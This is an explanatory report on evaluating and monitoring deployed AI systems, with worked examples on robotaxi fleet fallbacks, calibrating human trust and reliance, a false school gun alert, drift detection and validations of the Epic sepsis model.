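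Waymo told a state regulator in January that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic. Without those times, outsiders cannot calculate the total time that traffic was blocked, which is the most useful measure of harm here.

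Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps in deciding what to fix, but an evaluation of the deployed system has to cover both kinds of failure.

### Testing a whole fleet with limited human help

A simple calculation shows how the same fallback can work for 500 cars and fail for 1,000. Suppose each car in a blackout asks for help after every 10 minutes of driving, each request takes one minute to answer, and 50 staff are available. They can answer 50 requests a minute, which is the number that 500 moving cars produce. If there are more cars than that, the rest have to wait:

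| Cars in the blackout | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 minute |
| 500 | 45 | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 30 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 500 to 1,000 cars makes each stop ten times as long. Halving the staff for a fleet of 500 would have the same effect. The real situation would be worse, because the calculation ignores random surges in requests and assumes that stopped cars don't block one another. Smith noticed Waymo cars blocking one another in pictures of the power cut, and suggests managing them as one system rather than as independent cars.

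In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (*Advice, not control*, 2026). That is enough only if few cars need help at once. Waymo has since changed its software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power outage, and cars can then cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for help. This should reduce the backlog of requests, but it also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars judge these junctions well on their own. The alert also has to reach the cars, and Smith points out that a power cut could disable wireless networks, leaving cars without any remote help.

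A safety stop that protects one faulty car can endanger many passengers when a shared fault stops a hundred cars at once. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police suspected a system failure, which triggered the cars' safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some passengers were stuck on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no injuries. AP describes a passenger who read on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

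Operators can test for this in simulation by putting every car in one district into its fallback at the same time, then repeating the test with half the staff or no network. They can also run smaller drills on real streets to measure how long staff take to answer and to reach a stopped car. They should report the largest number of cars stopped at once, the longest waits, the total time cars block traffic lanes, and any delay to emergency vehicles.

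The tests also need to cover more than one kind of emergency. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Instructions for dark traffic lights would not have helped. In November, several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Pausing the service is a fallback for the whole fleet, and an evaluator can time it from when the first car stalls until the last one is out of traffic.

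## When should people trust a deployed system, and how is that trust measured?

Many fallbacks pass a problem to a person, who must decide whether to believe the system. People make the same decision in normal use, such as when a nurse hears an alarm or a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job in the conditions of use. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and reliance is what the person does with its output.

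How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Lee and See (2004) pointed out in *Trust in automation* that operators may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. A guard may doubt the gate camera but have no other view of the gate.

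### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

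Parasuraman and Riley also use "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without properly considering how it affects people's performance. Abuse can cause both of the other problems. If designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, most alarms will be false, and staff may stop responding.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. (A model's calibration, by contrast, concerns its own stated confidence.) Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Trust also needs resolution, meaning it changes substantially when the system's capability does, and specificity, meaning it reflects differences between functions, situations and moments.

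A camera model might be used equally often by day and at night, and be right 95% of the time by day but 70% at night. A guard who always expects 82.5% accuracy is correct on average, but trusts the camera too little by day and too much at night. If the guard's estimate falls only from 84% to 81% after dark, the guard's trust has poor resolution, meaning that it changes much less than the camera's accuracy does.

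How much people should trust a system depends on the job. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) uses the term "justified confidence" for trust that rests on test evidence, including tests under stress and with human operators. Someone still has to judge whether the measured error rate is acceptable. Checking an answer is worthwhile only if an error is likely or serious enough, so a guard might reasonably accept a security camera's answers by day but check them all at night if errors are more likely or more serious then.

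### Questionnaires, acceptance rates and reliance

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust, but they record attitudes, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

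Acceptance rates record behaviour but not whether it was right. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and a user accepts or rejects each answer:

| | System right (90 cases) | System wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 87 | 8 |
| User rejects | 3 | 2 |

If a system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a user corrects two of the ten errors but replaces three right answers with wrong ones, the final accuracy is 89%. That is slightly worse than the system alone, even though the user's 95% acceptance rate looks reasonable for a system that is right 90% of the time. Another user could accept all 90 right answers and correct five of the errors, which would give the same acceptance rate but a final accuracy of 95%.

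Measuring acceptance separately for right and wrong answers shows the difference. The first user accepted 8 of the 10 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and rejected 3 of the 90 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 3.3%.

Some of the accepted errors may be mistakes that the user would have made anyway. To find out, a researcher can ask for the user's own answer before showing the system's. Suppose the results were:

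| System's answer | User's first answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

In four of the eight accepted errors, the user had already made the same mistake. In the other four, the user gave up a right answer. Two measures use only the cases in which the user and the system disagree and one of them is right:

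$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{15}{18} = 83\% \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{2}{6} = 33\%$$

This user is good at accepting correction but bad at resisting wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers compare only the joint result of person and system with the person's result alone. By that measure, the result here would look excellent, because accuracy rose from 78% to 89%.

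Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance, and ten used relative AI reliance. Twenty studies used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, which many real workflows don't do. People who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see the advice first.

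Over-reliance, the share of a system's wrong answers that users accept, is hard to measure in good systems because they make few errors. If users accept 8 of 10 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing it to 10 percentage points either way would take about 60 errors, or 600 cases if the system is 90% accurate. Evaluators can plant extra errors to save time, but users who see more errors may become more careful than they would be in normal use.

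### Trust carried over from easy conditions

Most of a person's experience with a system comes from its most common conditions. A guard who uses the camera mostly by day, with the same mix of day and night as its benchmark, will see about 92.5% accuracy overall. If the guard judged the camera by that average, they would trust it too much at night, even if they remembered every result.

People also seem to adjust their expectations too slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people reacted less than the evidence justified to both an AI system's successes and its failures. It suggests showing users a running record, such as how many of the session's answers were correct. This record would help the guard only if it listed day and night separately.

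In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how 577 US adults responded to different patterns of error. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

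| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Reward × success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by 6 cents, while the value implied by the tool's record fell by 20 cents. Participants may have been slow to revise their view of the tool, but they also had to write their own instructions for it, so they may have doubted their own skill. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some people may still have bid less for the kind of diagram on which they had seen errors, which an average over all tasks might not show.

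Neither experiment moved people from easy conditions to hard ones, so they support this kind of carry-over only indirectly. An evaluator can test it by letting users work in easy conditions first, then introducing hard ones without warning and measuring over-reliance under both.

### False alarms and neglect

Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that comes from hearing too many alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarm events a day in intensive care, or about 40 an hour, so spending one minute on each would take 40 minutes of every hour. Estimates of how many alarms are useful vary widely. In one study 70.8% of alarms were valid, while in another only 16.9% correctly signalled a change in the patient or a problem with a machine.

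*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received an alarm-management manual. A response counted as ineffective if the nurse silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without investigating, or responded late. The share of ineffective responses fell from 61.1% to 53.06%, so the manual may have helped, but most responses were still ineffective.

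These figures cover all alarms, so they don't show how many emergencies nurses missed. An experienced nurse may recognise a loose sensor and rightly silence its alarm. As with acceptance rates, an evaluator needs to separate the alarms that required action from the rest. The study also did not vary the number of false alarms, so it can't show that they caused the neglect. A better test would reduce false alarms on some wards and compare how quickly nurses there and on other wards respond to real ones.

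### Updates that make errors harder to predict

An update can make a system more accurate but its users less successful. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with an online game in which workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI assistant suggested an answer for each object. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead choose a perfect calculation that earned nothing.

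With these payments, accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some workers. When the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares, these workers' results improved. When Marvin made new kinds of errors, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not changed.

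A worst case shows how this can happen. Suppose Marvin gets 20 of every 100 objects wrong, all of them blue squares. A worker who knows this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. After the update Marvin gets only 15 wrong, but none is a blue square. If the worker keeps the old habit, 15 of the 80 accepted answers are now wrong, and the earnings are

$$65 \times \$0.04 - 15 \times \$0.16 = \$0.20$$

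A newcomer who accepted everything would earn $1.00, so experience with the old version has become a handicap.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score to detect such updates:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

In the example, $C$ is 65/80, or 81%, so the new version fails on 19% of the cases where users could rely on the old one. In tests on predicting reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, $C$ ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper states that $C$ is 0 if all the new version's errors are new, which doesn't follow from the formula. Up to a point, penalising new errors more heavily during training improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

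The workers in the game saw the result of every decision at once and could relearn within minutes, but a doctor who predicts whether patients will return to hospital has to wait weeks for the result. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the performance of people and AI together eventually returns to its earlier level, but this may take longer if users don't understand what changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. An evaluator should therefore measure over-reliance before and after an update, and the supplier should tell users in which kinds of case the system makes new errors.

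### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the experiments used older AI that did not generate text or images.

An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern in a much larger set of results. Both analyses measure differences in standard deviations:

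| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 | 95% confidence interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The user in the yes-or-no example fits the pattern, with 78% accuracy alone and 89% with the system, while the system alone reaches 90%.

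Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update included the AI working alone, so most experiments could not show whether the person added anything. Part of the shortfall in the second row may come from the comparison method, because choosing the better of two measured scores favours whichever was higher by chance. The results also varied widely between experiments, so a negative average does not rule out a good combination for a particular job.

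Supervising an agent raises the same problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people worked with language-model agents that wrote a plan and then carried it out. Users could correct a faulty plan and stop risky actions, but their involvement sometimes made the results worse. Some users noticed a missing step only after the agent had started, when they could no longer change the plan. A buyer who intends to add human review should therefore test the system with and without that review.

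### Doctors' detection rates without AI

People who rely on a system may become worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

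The study compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

According to the review, the study did not assign patients at random, so the season, a general trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. For example, if doctors began to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining examinations would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The link remained after the study adjusted for some differences between patients and examinations. Still, three months in one country is too little to show whether the effect lasts or occurs elsewhere.

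The benefit of the AI is also uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials found higher detection rates with AI, but that more recent studies of ordinary practice have questioned the effect. If doctors do lose skill, a hospital can't assume they will perform at their old level when the AI is unavailable. It could measure their unaided performance by randomly scheduling some examinations without AI.

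### The Baltimore County gun alert

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School after an AI camera system mistook what was in his hand for a gun. He had been eating crisps. The system, Omnilert, searches footage from the schools' security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

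| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The model made an error, but human reviewers caught it within two minutes. A test that stopped at 7:06 would have counted the case as a success. The failure came afterwards, when the principal acted on the alert the reviewers had already rejected. Under the district's procedure, only the safety department was supposed to call the police, and principals received alerts just for information.

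The Banner reports that, according to Maryland's inspector general for education, the principal missed the cancellation after opening the video from a text message and enlarging the image. The inspector general found that doing this on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

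The mistake then became harder to stop. The inspector general found that the schools lose control of alert notifications once the police are involved (WMAR, *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The students' lawsuit alleges that eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched the student and three friends (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

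The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives more specific figures from the inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would need police. The others weren't all mistakes, because some were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

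Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms but could make the system miss more guns. In a separate lawsuit, a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school alleges that Omnilert failed to detect the attacker's handgun. No court has ruled on that claim.

Improving how people respond to alerts does not involve this trade-off. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the schools and ten from the police. If each had an independent 1% chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the alert, at least one of them would act on about 14% of cancelled alerts. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The district could test these changes with unannounced drills in which it sends an alert, cancels it two minutes later, and records who sees the cancellation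 and who would still have called the police.

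## How can performance be checked after release?

After release, an operator needs to check whether a system still works as well as it did in tests. The main obstacle is getting the ground truth, the correct answer for each output. A bank may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake, and it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. A specialist can check a system's reading of a scan, but that costs money. Privacy rules may stop anyone from reading the conversation in which a chatbot went wrong.

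### How an alert can change its own score

People act on a system's output, which can change the outcome evaluators later use to score it. Suppose a hospital uses an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Without the alert, 100 patients a month would develop sepsis. The alert flags 60 of them in time, along with 240 patients who would not develop it, so its sensitivity is 60% and 20% of its alerts are correct.

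Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of the cases. The records now show 80 cases, 40 of them flagged. The alert's sensitivity appears to be 50%, and only 13% of its alerts appear to be right. If doctors used the alert to prevent more cases, both figures would be even lower.

An alert can also appear more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis in hospital records by looking for organ damage together with antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert prompts doctors to order the antibiotics and the culture. Suppose the alert prevents no cases, but doctors place these orders for 20 flagged patients whose organ damage has another cause. Researchers would count those patients as sepsis cases, so the alert would appear to have caught 80 of 120 cases (67%) when it caught 60 of 100.

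### Seven methods, in order of rollout

| Method | What it detects | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside the current process | Broken data feeds, local accuracy, number of alerts | Hours for faults, weeks or months for accuracy | How staff respond |
| Release to a small share of users | Crashes, common errors, complaints | Hours to days | Rare faults, overloads |
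| Randomised comparison | Whether using the system improves outcomes | Months or longer | Effects of later updates |
| Fixed test cases sent through the live system | Changes in the model, software or settings | Minutes to hours | Changes in real inputs |
| Human review of a random sample | Errors on real cases | Days to weeks | Rare errors |
| Drift detectors | Changes in inputs or outputs | Hours to days | Changes in the right answer |
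| Incident reports | Failures that nobody planned for | Hours to years | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

In silent running, the model receives live data and the operator stores its outputs without showing them to staff, so the outputs can't affect treatment. This takes longer for rarer conditions. Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 cases, so a hospital with one sepsis case a day needs three months. Staff may object to hiding an alert that could save lives.

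Releasing an update to 1% of users limits the harm if the update is bad. But if a fault affects one request in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including it. A small release also wouldn't reveal an overload like the one that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

A randomised comparison gives the alert to some wards or patients and not to others, then compares outcomes such as deaths. It works even when the alert changes who gets sepsis, because nobody has to decide which alerts were right. But it needs many patients. If an alert cut deaths among sepsis patients from 10% to 8%, an evaluator would need about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number is higher because the alert can change who gets diagnosed, so a fair comparison has to include all patients, not only those diagnosed with sepsis.

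Fixed test cases separate changes in the system from changes in the world. A hospital could run the records of 50 invented patients through the alert every night and compare the scores with those from the day of release. Since the inputs are identical, a lasting change in the scores must come from the system. The hospital has to keep the invented patients out of its real records. Anthropic promised continuous tests on its live servers after its earlier checks missed the faults of August 2025.

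Human reviewers should also check cases that triggered no alert, because the missed cases are among them. If 2% of unflagged patients have sepsis, a random sample of 200 unflagged patients will include about four missed cases, too few to show whether that rate has changed. A second AI model can review far more cases, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking, so people still need to check some of its conclusions.

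Incident reports can reveal problems that no test covered, but they are a poor way to measure how common a problem is. A rise in reports may only mean that more people are using the system. Rao and colleagues write that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria and that organisations have little incentive to report. A participant in their workshops said that pop-up surveys get answers only from unhappy users, if anyone answers at all.

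### A drift test, step by step

A drift detector compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period, so it needs no ground truth. One of the simplest is the chi-squared test. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the ages of its patients have changed since it installed the sepsis alert:

1. It records the share of patients in each age group over a reference year.
2. It multiplies those shares by this week's 500 patients to get the expected number in each group, $E$.
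3. It counts the actual number, $O$.
4. It calculates $(O-E)^2/E$ for each group and adds up the results.

| Age | Reference share | Expected | Observed | $(O-E)^2/E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 150 | 120 | 6.0 |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 200 | 190 | 0.5 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 150 | 190 | 10.7 |
| Total | 100% | 500 | 500 | 17.2 |

If the mix of patients had not changed, the total would exceed 6.0 in 5% of weeks and reach 17.2 in about one week in 5,000. The hospital can conclude that its patients are now older.

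Running many tests at the 5% threshold produces regular false alarms. A hospital that checked 40 measurements a week would get two a week on average. Large samples, meanwhile, make even trivial changes statistically significant. For a service with 50,000 users a week, the total would be 33 if the youngest group grew from 30% to 31% and the oldest shrank to 29%. Operators should therefore also decide how large a change has to be before it matters.

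Even a large drift may do no harm. For example, an alert that catches 60% of sepsis cases in every age group will still catch 60% if the patient population gets older, although staff will get more alerts because older people develop sepsis more often.

Accuracy can also fall with no visible drift. Suppose the hospital has 40 sepsis cases a month and the alert catches 24 of them. A new infection then causes 10 more cases a month, and the alert misses them all because the patients' recorded measurements look normal. Sensitivity falls from 60% to 48%, but the ages, test results and number of alerts stay the same. The hospital would detect the loss only by checking outcomes or having people review cases.

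Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish these two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rules linking them to the right answers still hold, and a well-trained model may still handle them. In a semantic shift, the rules change. Flehmig and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag covariate shifts, since this can cause many false alarms. Their own proposal, which they have not tested, is to show a human operator how the system reached its output whenever a detector flags an unfamiliar input. The operator can then decide whether to switch to a fallback.

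The monitors also need testing. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend feeding them deliberately altered data before release to check that they raise an alarm, and keeping logs so that engineers can study the failures a monitor missed.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

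In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUROC was only 0.63. Its sensitivity was 33%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. It flagged nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

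Much of the gap probably came from the choice of ground truth. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from IHPI, the university's health policy institute, explains that Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a doctor had intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Such a model can score well by repeating what doctors already suspect, without helping patients whose sepsis they have missed.

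Results from later checks were similar on average but varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUROC of 0.65 from three studies with 922,754 cases in total. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

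In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can train on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

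| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Each hospital needs its own check. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alert would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and probably far fewer. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

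The last row matters because the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

The results also depend on what evaluators count. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues treated each score as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 high scores for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

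The sites kept the old version running silently, and the new one did better at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This comparison may favour the new version, because only its alerts reached doctors, who may then have ordered the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis label. Wong and colleagues point out that the sepsis rate didn't change when the new version replaced the old one. That is reassuring, but the rate would also stay the same if each version's alerts, while it was live, led to sepsis labels for 20 extra patients it had flagged, and those labels would make the live version look more accurate. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

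The new version also performed well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when only warnings that came before doctors' first orders for antibiotics, cultures or a related blood test counted. It still had an advantage, because its developers trained it on the same definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used to score it, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The study gives one overall result per site, for periods of 2 to 17 months just after installation, so it can't show whether accuracy changed over time. It did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

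Some sepsis models have performed well at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to another health system's emergency departments and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960. Wong and colleagues think sepsis that begins outside the hospital is easier to predict, so emergency departments may be an easier setting.

### Official guidance and open disputes

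Official documents on monitoring mostly list problems and open questions. Rao and colleagues' report for NIST divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. It does not prescribe methods for any of the six. Participants in its workshops complained that they lacked trusted standards, and some didn't know what to measure.

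The US Food and Drug Administration's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) put similar questions to people who make, use or study medical AI. It asked which measures they use, what triggers a closer look, and how they balance expert review with automated monitoring. It noted that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The document says it is neither draft nor final guidance.

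Participants in the NIST workshops did not agree on who should monitor a system or who should fix any problems found. Some doubted that companies' checks on their own compliance could be trusted, while others worried about cost and paperwork. Participants also asked whether checks should follow a schedule or respond to events, and how to divide the work between people and software.

How often an operator needs to check depends partly on how much undetected harm it will tolerate. In the earlier lender example, a fault causes 300 extra wrong decisions a day, so a lender that would accept at most 100 has to detect it within eight hours. Monthly human review is too slow for that, but fixed test cases might catch the fault in time.

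The EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but Flehmig and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe techniques. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework likewise leaves organisations to design their own assessments.

NIST is also working on how to respond to incidents. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separate attacks on AI systems from harm that the systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Their planned recommendations on malfunction focus on national security and public safety, so many ordinary errors, such as a missed diagnosis, might fall outside them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about the same event, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

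### Privacy and the inspection of failures

To find out why a system failed, an investigator usually needs records of the input, the output and what happened next. These records may contain a patient's history or a private conversation. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that companies often cannot legally share activity logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent this. Even with names removed, the times and details in an incident report can identify someone.

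One compromise is to publish only summaries, but these lose detail. If a monitoring tool reports only topics that at least 1,000 users have raised, a dangerous answer that reached 12 people will never appear. A company can instead ask users who report a problem for permission to read that conversation. This gives engineers real failures to study, but it leaves out every user who didn't notice an error.

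In a study by Wong and colleagues, each health system ran the same analysis on its own patient records and shared only the results. The combined results show that the alert is less accurate in Michigan than in Cleveland, but only people with access to Michigan's records can examine the cases it missed there.
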